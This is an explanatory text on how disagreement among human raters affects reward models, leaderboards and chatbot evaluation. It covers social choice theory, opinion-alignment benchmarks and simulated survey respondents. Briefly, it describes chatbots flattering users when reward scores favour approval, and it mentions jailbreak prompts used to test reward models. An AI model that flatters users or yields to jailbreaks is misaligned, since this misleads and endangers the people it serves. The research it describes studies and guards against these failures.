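A judge can also predict the share of people who would prefer each reply. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is better than giving a single verdict when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply B. One way to score a prediction is to take the squared difference between the predicted probability of B and each person's choice, counted as 1 for B and 0 for A. A judge that gives B a probability of 100% has an average error of 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1², or 0.40. A judge that predicts 60% has an average error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24, which is the lowest possible.

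The researchers trained judges in two ways. The first used ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs and taught the judge to state the share of votes for B. The second used one vote on each of 50,000 pairs and gave the judge a smaller reward the larger its squared error. The second approach worked better with the same total number of votes, but the two differed in training method as well as data. The votes for training and the main test came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different characters, so the results don't show that the judges can predict how real people's votes would split.

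Zhang and colleagues did use human ratings. Their reward model predicts each reply's average score and how widely people's scores will vary. Given one pair of replies that strongly split annotators and one pair they agreed on, it identified the split pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, while ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance. It predicted people's choices about as accurately as the ordinary models did.

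Predicting how annotators will split is right when a decision depends on how many people object. A developer might accept a joke that 5% of people find offensive but not one that 40% do. But the prediction doesn't show who the 40% are, or whether the same people are always in the minority.

### Predicting individual verdicts

To find that out, we need a model that predicts each annotator's verdict separately. Aroyo and colleagues cite earlier work by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, who trained a model that shared most of its parts across annotators and kept the rest separate for each one. This improved predictions on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech.

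Jury learning, a method from 2022, has the evaluator choose explicitly whose verdicts count. The evaluator trains a model on the verdicts of known annotators, decides on the mix of people for a jury, and draws jurors to match. The model predicts each juror's verdict and combines the results, usually over many juries.

Suppose that 70% of small-business owners prefer the blunt reply to the café owner, but only 40% of other people do. With a jury of six owners and six others, the blunt reply would average 6.6 votes out of 12 and win more often than it lost. With three owners and nine others, it would average 5.7 votes and lose more often than it won. The evaluator has to defend the mix of jurors, but at least other people can see it and object.

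A model of this kind can also exceed the 60% ceiling on an item split 3 to 2, because it can predict "blunt" for three annotators and "kind" for the other two.

This approach is right when an evaluator has many judgements from each annotator and either knows whom a decision affects or wants a chatbot to suit individual users. DICES is well suited to it because each person judged 350 conversations. With only a few judgements per person, the model has to rely on group averages, and it may predict that a particular business owner wants bluntness because most other business owners do.

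## Two groups and one score: what averaging does to divided preferences

Most reward models learn from comparisons without any record of who made them or what those people were looking for. They give each reply one score, even when people disagree about it.

### One reward model for two aims

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studied a disagreement with a known cause. It used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators compared two replies in the same conversation. In half of the comparisons they picked the more helpful and honest reply, and in the other half the more harmless one. The two aims conflict when someone asks for something dangerous, because a refusal is harmless but doesn't help.

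The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves, without the labels showing which aim each comparison served. They tested all three on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, such as a request for a Wikipedia article on the tools for cutting down a stop sign. Each prompt came with a safe reply and a harmful one, and the researchers counted how often each model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which of two replies was more helpful.

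| Training data | Scored the harmful reply higher | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness judged helpfulness no better than chance. The combined model kept most of the accuracy, but it scored the harmful reply higher a quarter of the time. These figures describe only the reward models, and a chatbot trained with them might have given harmful replies more or less often.

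Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the reward model. In this experiment it was the annotators' instructions, but it can also be an annotator's identity or mood. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training on their choices teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Omitting it spares the majority a small annoyance, but a few students may never learn how they could afford college.

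### Three replies to the café owner

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks replies by their average win rate against all the others, which is the same order that a voting rule called the Borda count produces. Under that rule, a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

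Suppose a chatbot could send the café owner three replies. Reply x praises his plan, y works through the figures kindly, and z works through them harshly. Of the people judging, 60% rank the replies x, y, z, from best to worst. The other 40% want the figures worked through even if the tone is harsh, so they rank the replies y, z, x.

| Pair | Real share choosing the first | Share according to the Bradley–Terry fit |
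|---|---|---|
| x against y | 60% | 42% |
| x against z | 60% | 78% |
| y against z | 100% | 82% |

Reply x beats both y and z 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 0.6. Reply y wins only 40% of the time against x but always beats z, so it averages 0.7. Reply z averages 0.2. The fit therefore ranks y first, 53 points ahead of x on Arena's scale, even though most people prefer x to y.

This happens because the best-fitting scores make each reply's predicted wins add up to its real wins. For x, the real win rates are 0.6 and 0.6, and the fitted ones are 0.42 and 0.78. Both sets add up to 1.2. The fit can be wrong about every pair as long as these totals match, and the reply with the larger total gets the higher score.

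If z is removed, x beats y 60 to 40 and comes first, even though nobody ranked z first or changed their mind about x and y. On real Arena votes, Fleisig and colleagues moved one model from 19th place to 4th by adding ten copies of a well-chosen rival. Voters can also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer z to y, the average for y would fall to 0.4 and x would win.

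There is a good case for calling y a fair compromise. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank x last. But most people would rather have x, and the votes don't show how much they would mind getting y. Suppose we could measure satisfaction from 0 to 1, and it looked like one of these:

| | Majority: x, y, z | Minority: x, y, z | Average for x | Average for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
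| Case 1 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Case 2 | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

Both cases produce the same votes, even though y is a very good compromise in case 1 and the wrong answer in case 2.

The comparison with z gives some information about strength of feeling, since 40% of people dislike the praise enough to prefer a harsh reply. That counts in favour of y, but the result depends on which third reply was in the test. If the third reply were a clumsier version of x that everyone ranked just below x, the averages would be 0.8 for x and 0.4 for y. The average win rate is therefore a reasonable guide when the rivals are replies people would really get, but a poor one when somebody chose them arbitrarily.

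### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each reply. In one version the range is a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(SD of A² + SD of B²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Training fits the means and standard deviations to the recorded choices. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. The spread represents disagreement, so it doesn't vanish as more comparisons come in.

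The researchers used the spread to detect hidden context by calculating how much of the variation in scores came from the replies. With the bell-curve version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the mixture. A developer without the labels might notice from such a drop that the data mixed two aims, but would need something to compare it with. The other version gave 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.41 for the mixture.

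Predicting a spread did not by itself make the reward models safer. They scored the harmful reply higher 30.5% and 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary combined model did. They improved when the researchers scored each reply by the first percentile of its range. Suppose a harmful reply has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The first percentile lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at −1.33 for the harmful reply and −0.20 for the refusal, so the refusal scores higher despite its lower mean.

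Scoring this way cut the rate to 20.3% with the bell-curve version and 13.4% with the other. Both versions matched annotators' helpfulness judgments about 66% of the time, two percentage points less often than the ordinary model.

This method gives the people who object most to a reply something close to a veto. That is reasonable for jailbreaks, where the objection is that a reply could hurt someone. In the café example, though, people are divided over both the praise and the harsh reply, so a bland reply that nobody minds might get the highest cautious score even though people don't find it useful. The method is most useful when nobody recorded which aim each comparison served, because developers who know the aims can avoid this problem by training two reward models and deciding openly how to combine them.

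### What Condorcet and Arrow proved

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majority preferences can be circular even when no individual's are. Suppose a third of voters rank three chatbots A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each chatbot has an average win rate of 0.5, so a leaderboard would show a three-way tie.

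Such a cycle needs at least three options and a particular pattern of disagreement. It can't arise if replies differ only in length and each person likes a reply less the further it is from their ideal length. Cycles also seem to matter little on Arena, where Bakshi and colleagues found that statistical models designed to capture them predicted new votes hardly any better.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, first published in 1950, is more general. It concerns rules that take a ranking from each of a finite number of voters and return one collective ranking of at least three options. Arrow asked for these conditions:

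- **Any votes:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and always returns a complete ranking without cycles. Ties are allowed.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- **Independence:** the collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.
- **No dictator:** there is no single voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

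Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four. Ranking by average win rate fails independence, because dropping z in the café example reverses the order of x and y. Deciding each pair by majority vote satisfies independence but can produce a cycle, which isn't a ranking.

So no formula for ranking three or more chatbots can meet all the conditions, however many votes it uses. But the theorem does not show that every leaderboard is arbitrary. With only two chatbots, a simple majority vote meets all the conditions. With more, several rules may still give the same order on the votes people actually cast. The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. Scores from 0 to 10 would add information about strength of feeling, but only if people shared a scoring standard. A chatbot that gives different people different replies doesn't need a collective ranking to choose those replies.

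### Broken axioms and lost satisfaction

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of analysis to reward models. It considers Arrow's unanimity condition, which it calls Pareto optimality, and pairwise majority consistency. The second condition requires that if the majority verdicts on all pairs form a consistent ranking, the rule returns that ranking. The Bradley–Terry fit fails this condition in the café example, where the majorities give x, y, z but the fit gives y, x, z.

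Ge and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry can also fail unanimity when a reward model scores replies by adding up weighted features. Suppose the features are warmth and detail, and that 60% of people value both equally while the other 40% dislike warmth and don't care about detail. Reply A has one unit less warmth than reply B and two units more detail. Everyone prefers A, by one point for the majority (−1 + 2) and one point for the minority. But the reward model has only one weight for each feature, and those weights also have to fit comparisons between many other replies. If warmth ends up with more than twice the weight of detail, the reward model scores B higher than A.

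*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulated an electorate split 60 to 40 in this way. As the number of comparisons grew, Bradley–Terry eventually broke both conditions in every run. Ge and colleagues' alternative avoids this. It starts from Copeland's method, which ranks options by how many other options they beat in majority votes, and it never overrides a unanimous preference.

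These results prove that such failures can happen, but not that they are common. Large reward models learn their own features, which gives them more flexibility to fit everyone's choices. Leaderboards fit a separate, unconstrained score for each chatbot, so they satisfy unanimity when every pair gets the same number of votes, though they can still violate majority consistency.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much satisfaction people lose because votes don't show strength of feeling. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average satisfaction that any option could have given, divided by the average that the rule's choice gives, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people might get half of what was possible. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and each person follows a Bradley–Terry formula of their own:

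P(a person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (satisfaction from A − satisfaction from B)))

A higher β means that people pick the option they like better more reliably. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For ranking by average win rate, they could only prove that the distortion is at most the square of that figure.

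| β | Chance of picking a perfect option over a worthless one | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Proven limit for average win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

More reliable voters give worse guarantees because, when people nearly always pick what they like better, a vote based on a slight preference looks the same as one based on a strong preference. Suppose β is 5, and 20% of people get a satisfaction of 1 from one special reply and 0 from the rest. The other 80% get 0 from the special reply and 0.1 from each of the others. Every reply then wins about half its comparisons, so the votes give no basis for choosing between them. Yet average satisfaction is 0.20 with the special reply and 0.08 with any other, a ratio of 2.5.

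A voting rule called maximal lotteries has the lowest possible distortion. It picks an option at random, with the probabilities set so that no other option would beat the pick on average. In Condorcet's cycle, each chatbot gets a probability of one third. In the café example, the rule always picks x. In case 1, that gives people 0.60 when y would have given 0.94, so even a rule with the lowest possible distortion sometimes picks the worse option.

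According to Gölz and colleagues, the top chatbot on Arena could in principle be several times less useful to the average user than one ranked lower. This is a worst case, and is little guide to how far off the current leaderboard is. They also warn that the loss can grow without limit if some pairs of chatbots come up far more often than others, as they do on Arena. Arena gives votes on those common pairs less weight, which should help.

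### Who the top of a leaderboard leaves out

People who use a leaderboard often try several of the top chatbots, so it matters whether each of them finds a good one near the top. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary electorates choosing among six chatbots, A to F. In one, 60% of users rank them from A to F and 40% rank them from F to A. In the other, ten equal groups have more varied rankings, but the votes between any two chatbots split the same way. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks the chatbots from A to F in both. The top three include every user's favourite in the varied electorate, but in the divided one they are the three chatbots that 40% of users like least.

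The test for this is called local stability. A top three fails if more than a third of users prefer the same outside chatbot to all three. For a top five the limit is a fifth, and so on. The divided electorate's top three fails because 40% of users prefer F to all of A, B and C.

Haghtalab and colleagues tested whether this could happen on Arena, using the top 20 models and the 20 largest prompt categories in a public set of votes. They simulated users whose rankings varied around the ranking for one category. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five both failed. With more variation, only the top five failed, and with a lot of variation, nothing failed.

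These simulated users each cared about one kind of request, whereas a real person may ask for both Python code and a wedding speech. The result shows that the overall ranking can neglect some kinds of request, which Arena's separate category rankings partly address, but it doesn't show that the ranking excludes any group of people.

Haghtalab and colleagues' method builds the ranking in rounds, each time looking for chatbots that suit users the earlier picks served badly. It passed every test in the simulation. The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results, and for a full ranking of fewer than about 64 chatbots it rules out nothing. The method also has to choose which pairs of chatbots each user compares, so Arena couldn't apply it to the votes it already has.

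### Choosing a different rule

Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should choose a voting rule deliberately. They consider independence of clones important, meaning that adding a near-copy of an option shouldn't help or hurt the original. Average win rates lack this property, since adding a worse version of an option would help the original. This matters on Arena, where laboratories enter several versions of the same chatbot.

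No rule is best for every purpose. A developer can defend following the majority if they must send everyone the same reply and have reason to think that feelings are equally strong on both sides. Someone publishing a list for readers to try should worry more about local stability. An evaluator can also easily apply several rules to the same votes and report where the rankings differ. If Copeland's method and average win rates agree on the top five, choosing between them doesn't affect that part of the ranking.

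### Separate scores for groups and persons

Another solution is to stop averaging the two groups' preferences and tailor replies to each group. If half of users score reply A as 1 and reply B as 0, and the other half do the reverse, any policy that treats all users alike has an average score of 0.5, while sending each half its preferred reply raises the average to 1.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a way to do this when groups overlap. For example, a 30-year-old parent who works from home belongs to three groups but can get only one reply. Their method keeps separate probabilities over the replies for each group and blends those of the user's groups. It needs only one comparison from each user, which it uses to update the probabilities for every group that user belongs to.

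They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, from which they simulated the comparisons. Distortion here measures how far each group's satisfaction falls short of what the best single policy for that group would have given. For the worst-off group, it averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with a version of maximal lotteries that treated everyone alike. Picking one of the four coffees at random, with equal chances, scored 1.12. Most of the improvement therefore came from not sacrificing small groups to the majority, and only a little from learning what each group liked. The researchers also chose the groups after seeing some of the data.

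To evaluate a chatbot this way, a tester would collect new comparisons from members of each group, report a separate score for each group, and look at the lowest score as well as the average. The survey evidence on age and politics suggests that some of these scores would differ.

A common type of personal reward model learns features of replies from everyone's comparisons, then estimates each person's weights for those features from a few of their own comparisons. Suppose reply x scores 3 for warmth and 1 for detail, and y scores 2 and 3. With the average person's weights of 1 and 1, x gets 4 points and y gets 5. The café owner's weights are 2 for warmth and 0.5 for detail, so for him x gets 6.5 and y gets 5.5. A tester would check how well the model predicts his later choices, and whether it does better than the average model.

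The problem with a personal score is that a chatbot trained on it would probably learn to praise the café owner's plan because he likes praise. The average score discouraged this, since most people with no savings at stake would choose the figures, but a personal score removes their influence. It could also lead a chatbot to tell someone that their political opponents are fools because they like hearing it. Coffee is an easier case, because whether the person likes it is most of what matters.

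Average scores also reward flattery if enough people enjoy it, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed on a large scale. Defenders of personal scores can point this out, but it is an argument against relying on approval at all and does little to justify personal scores.

They can also argue that the café owner has a right to decide, and that the chatbot shouldn't lecture him if he has seen the figures and wants encouragement. This is a good argument, but it doesn't justify withholding the figures just because his past choices suggest he would rather not know.

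A better solution is to limit the personal score to matters such as tone, length and technical level, and use a common standard for which facts and warnings the reply must contain. The café owner would get a warmer version of y. A tester could send the same plan from simulated users with different tastes and check that the warning about his savings appeared every time. This would work well for clear cases, but the protection depends on somebody else deciding what he needs to hear, and people will disagree about some of those decisions.

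The personal score could also be trained on what he says he wants on reflection, or on his verdict a year later. In PRISM, people's stated wishes correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for their choices, so a score trained on stated wishes might behave quite differently. A verdict a year later is hard to collect and may come after he has lost the money.

### Three ways to be pluralistic

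*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways for a chatbot to serve people who disagree, each of which needs a different test.

**Overton pluralism** means that a single reply sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that people consider acceptable in public debate. To test it, an evaluator would have to decide which answers to a question are reasonable, perhaps using a survey and a panel of experts, and then count how many the reply presents fairly. A reply that covers three of five reasonable answers would score 60%.

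Votes are a poor way to test whether a chatbot is balanced on questions that divide people. Suppose 60% of people hold one view and 40% the opposite, and everyone ranks a reply for their own side first, a balanced reply second and the other side's reply last. When each reply is compared with the other two, the majority's reply wins 60% of the votes on average and the balanced reply wins 50%. A chatbot trained on those votes would learn to take the majority's side, even though nobody ranked the balanced reply last.

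**Steerable pluralism** means that a chatbot can answer from a particular point of view when asked. To test this, an evaluator would ask it to reply as, say, a cautious accountant or a devout Catholic would, and have people who fit the description judge the reply. A chatbot could do this well and still give one-sided answers when the user doesn't ask for a particular point of view.

**Distributional pluralism** means that a chatbot's answers, over many runs, vary in the same proportions as a population's answers. If 60% of people would tell the café owner to keep his savings and 40% would tell him to go ahead, the chatbot should give each piece of advice at about those rates. An evaluator would ask the same question a thousand times and compare the chatbot's shares with the population's. A chatbot that said "keep your savings" 95% of the time would be off by 35 percentage points. Sorensen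 and colleagues reported evidence that standard training on human preferences may reduce this variety.

Distributional pluralism would make little sense for the café owner, because the advice he got would depend on chance. It makes much more sense for a model that stands in for a population, such as one a pollster uses to guess how a survey will turn out.

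## OpinionQA and simulated respondents: predicting opinions with language models

A pollster who relied on a model in this way would need to know how closely its answers match the public's. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called OpinionQA to measure this. The researchers gave nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They then compared the models' answers with those of the survey respondents as a whole and of 60 demographic groups.

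Some researchers make such comparisons to learn whose views a chatbot expresses when people ask it about abortion or guns. Others want a model that can replace survey respondents or the people who judge chatbots. A model can be good at answering users and bad at imitating respondents, or the reverse. For example, a model that gives every user a fair account of the arguments about bank lending may be a good chatbot, but it is a poor imitation of the café owner, who is sure that banks are too timid.

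### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

A survey gives the share of people who chose each answer, and a language model gives each answer a probability. Santurkar and colleagues compared the two using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the public's answers would have to move to match the model's.

Suppose a survey asks how much people trust banks. 40% say "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all", while the model puts all its probability on "a fair amount". To match the model, 40% of people would have to move down one step, 20% up one step and 10% up two steps. That is an average of 0.8 steps per person, out of a possible three, so

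alignment = 1 − 0.8 / 3 = 0.73

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and the overall score is the average over all questions. The measure accounts for the order of the answers, so a model that always output "not at all" would score only 0.33.

It also rewards a model for being vague. In this example, a model that picked one of the four answers at random would score 0.83, while one that always gave the public's most common answer would score 0.67. This may partly explain why ada, one of the smallest models tested, scored highest for every ideological and income group.

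### What the tests of 2023 found

All nine models matched the American public's opinions less closely than the least typical of the 60 groups did. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans were from each other on climate change.

OpenAI's models trained on human feedback did worse than its base models. The most recent, text-davinci-003, scored 0.72 for liberals and 0.66 for very conservative people. On most questions it gave one answer a probability above 99%. One such answer was approval of President Biden, on which real Democrats' views varied far more. These models' answers were closest to those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes, which partly fits the annotators OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT, but the researchers could not tell who had trained the commercial models. All nine models represented people over 65, widowed people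 and frequent churchgoers poorly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a given group helped only modestly.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, using a different distance measure that ignores the order of the answers. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the questions were asked in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, its answers were still not closest to those of people who speak these languages.

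Naming a country in the prompt had a bigger effect, but it could produce a stereotype. About 31% of both Americans and Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default. Asking it how a Russian would respond raised this to 73.9%, more than double the actual share.

These models are obsolete. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) repeated the comparison with newer ones. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment across countries, at 0.86, and several older models scored nearly as high. Every model matched opinion in some countries much better than in others.

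### Political slant in current chatbots

Multiple-choice answers are not a very good guide to what chatbots write in conversation, as Santurkar and colleagues acknowledged, so later studies have examined whole replies. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the Washington Post put political questions to six leading models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its replies, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%.

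The result for ChatGPT depended heavily on the instructions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun that gave similar results under the newspaper's conditions, which included a 30-word limit. Without the limit, the share of replies with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%. Without any of the newspaper's standing instructions, it fell to 34%. A 30-word reply has little room for arguments from both sides, so the lower figures probably reflect ordinary use better, although 34% is still a noticeable lean.

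The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected replies to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies, and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the replies' slant. According to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' replies as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. On average, ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

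When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the replies less biased and of higher quality. In his essay *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports similar results from a later round covering models released by late summer 2025. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to replies that evaluators had scored as unslanted. This suggests that voters don't only want to hear their own side, but people may also be more inclined to call a reply unslanted because they like it, and the ratings alone can't rule this out.

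Elon Musk's Grok was the most left-leaning model in that round. Yet *A Large-Scale Human Evaluation of AI Responses* found that Grok's default replies did not lean liberal, while those of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama did. The two studies used different questions and may have tested different versions of Grok, so neither result necessarily holds for Grok in general.

### Mirror the public, present several views, or abstain

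If a chatbot should mirror the public, it should give each answer as often as survey respondents do. This has some democratic appeal, because no company would choose the chatbot's politics. But the public can be prejudiced or wrong about facts, and Santurkar and colleagues warned developers against blindly optimising a model for their measure. Publics also differ between countries. When a survey asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy. Matching survey shares would also make the answer each user gets depend on chance, as with distributional pluralism.

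A reply can instead present several views. *A Large-Scale Human Evaluation of AI Responses* found that replies could win high approval from both sides on all 20 issues it covered, even where the sides strongly disagreed. The danger is false balance. To show that neutrality and truth can conflict, Hall cites a February 2024 reply in which Gemini declined to say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. He also told Harrison that neutral replies may favour the status quo.

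Abstaining is the safest choice for a company, and it makes sense when someone asks whom to vote for. But a chatbot that won't discuss the death penalty is useless to a student writing an essay about it. American broadcasters faced a similar choice from 1949, when the Fairness Doctrine required them to present contrasting views on controversial subjects. According to Hall, many people believe the doctrine led broadcasters to avoid those subjects altogether.

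Presenting several views is the best-supported approach to questions about values. When the evidence is overwhelming, a chatbot should say so, whatever the polls show. It can decline to recommend a candidate and still help a voter compare the candidates' policies. An evaluator who accepts this should check factual claims against the evidence. The evaluator should test the rest for Overton pluralism by asking people on each side whether a reply describes their view fairly, rather than by checking whether replies match the survey shares.

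### People simulated from a description

Recruiting thousands of people to judge the fairness of each new model is expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI have used their own models to grade political bias. Hall objects that these grades often differ from how Americans see the same replies. He told Harrison in May 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately, but might in future.

Using language models in place of survey respondents became popular after Lisa Argyle and colleagues published *Out of One, Many* in 2023. They wrote short first-person descriptions of real participants in US election surveys, including their age, race and party, and had GPT-3 predict how each had voted. GPT-3's predictions were right for roughly 85% to 90% of people. However, a person's vote is one of the easier things to predict about them, because party membership already predicts most American votes.

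For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. They then gave a language model each person's transcript and had it answer survey questions as that person would. The model's answers matched the person's own about 69% of the time on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

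People don't always match themselves either. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they gave the same answer about 81% of the time. Park and colleagues therefore divided one figure by the other:

normalised accuracy = 69% / 81% = 0.85

The division accounts for simulation errors that arise because people change their answers. Suppose the café owner says on Monday that banks are too timid, and two weeks later that they are about right. A simulation that predicts "about right" both times is wrong on Monday and correct two weeks later. Without a retest, we can't tell how many of its errors come from changes like this.

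A score of 0.85 can still seem better than it is, because tossing a coin would score 0.62 on a yes-or-no question that people answer consistently 81% of the time. In Park and colleagues' study, simulations based only on demographic facts scored about 0.71, so the interviews added about 0.14.

Normalised accuracy can exceed 1, for the same reason that a judge can match annotators more often than they match each other. If the café owner answers "too timid" 90% of the time, two of his answers will agree 82% of the time, so a simulation that always says "too timid" will get a normalised accuracy of 1.10.

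### Digital twins and how they fail

A simulated respondent built from detailed data about one real person is often called a digital twin. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built twins from people's answers to hundreds of questions, and in 2025 compared them with their human counterparts in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between the twins' answers and their counterparts' averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would mean the twins differed from each other in exactly the way the people did.

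Accuracy can be high even when the correlation is weak. If 80% of people say yes to a question, a set of twins that all say yes will be right 80% of the time but won't show who says no. The detailed data helped predict how people differed, but it did little to improve predictions of their exact answers or of the average.

The twins' answers also varied less than the people's, so a chatbot evaluation that uses twins can make a divided public look almost unanimous. If 60% of real people prefer the blunt reply to the café owner and 95% of their twins do, a developer might drop the kind reply without learning that two in five people wanted it.

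Some people are also harder to simulate than others. In the study by Peng, Toubia and colleagues, twins did better for people who were more educated, richer and politically moderate. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) describes models trained on the known opinions of Swiss candidates, German parties and US voters. Training them to reason before answering generally improved their predictions, but they consistently did worse on centre and right-wing profiles and had trouble predicting neutral answers. The results for moderates conflict, perhaps because the two studies used such different people, questions and methods.

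General-purpose models without such training do no better. In *AlignSurvey* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 predicted between 33% and 54% of answers correctly on three surveys. On one of them, DeepSeek-R1 was right 47% of the time but scored only 7% on F1, a measure that falls when a model misses the less common answers. It probably relied on common answers and missed most of the others. These models are now at least one generation old, and newer ones may do better.

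### Predicting one annotator's verdicts

Survey opinions are only indirect evidence about how people judge chatbots. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested directly how well preferences can be predicted. In the study, 32 trained annotators compared pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. Each annotator made 100 judgements per task, choosing either reply or "neutral".

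The researchers set aside 60 of each annotator's judgements for testing. To predict one, they showed a language model up to eight of the same annotator's other judgements. The model first predicted whether the annotator would have a preference and then, if so, which reply they would prefer. Some versions of the prompt also included a record of the annotator's clicks and reading times, or a transcript of the annotator explaining each choice while watching a replay of their own session.

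| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| The same model with eight explained examples | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The explanations improved predictions most, while the clicks and reading times usually made them worse. Examples from the annotator being predicted also worked better than examples from someone else, by about three to four percentage points on average, so the model did learn something about individuals.

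He and colleagues found that the simulations had no significant advantage over a rule that ignores the replies and always gives the annotator's own most common answer. They put more weight on the cases where an annotator had disagreed with the majority, because predicting the majority's answer would always fail there. The simulations were right in 36% to 37% of those cases, compared with the 33% expected from picking one of the three answers at random.

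Helpfulness judgements were especially hard to predict for annotators who often chose "neutral". This could be a serious problem for evaluations with many ties, such as HUMAINE's verdicts on trust and safety. He and colleagues also did not ask annotators to repeat any judgements, so it is unclear how close 58% is to the best possible score.

### The ELOQUENT contest

ELOQUENT, a European research workshop, ran a public contest in 2025 on predicting preferences. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 1,242 reply pairs judged by 15 native English speakers. For each pair, an annotator rated relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality separately, choosing from "A is better", "B is better", "both are good" and "both are bad".

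Butenko, who led the annotation, says in *Modeling human preference* that judging a pair took 10 to 15 minutes on average. She found "simply too many valid points of view" among her colleagues for any guidelines to be objective. The annotators completed an average of 87 tasks each, which works out to roughly one annotator per pair. Entrants therefore had to predict the choice of a single unknown person, and no one could measure how often a second person would have agreed.

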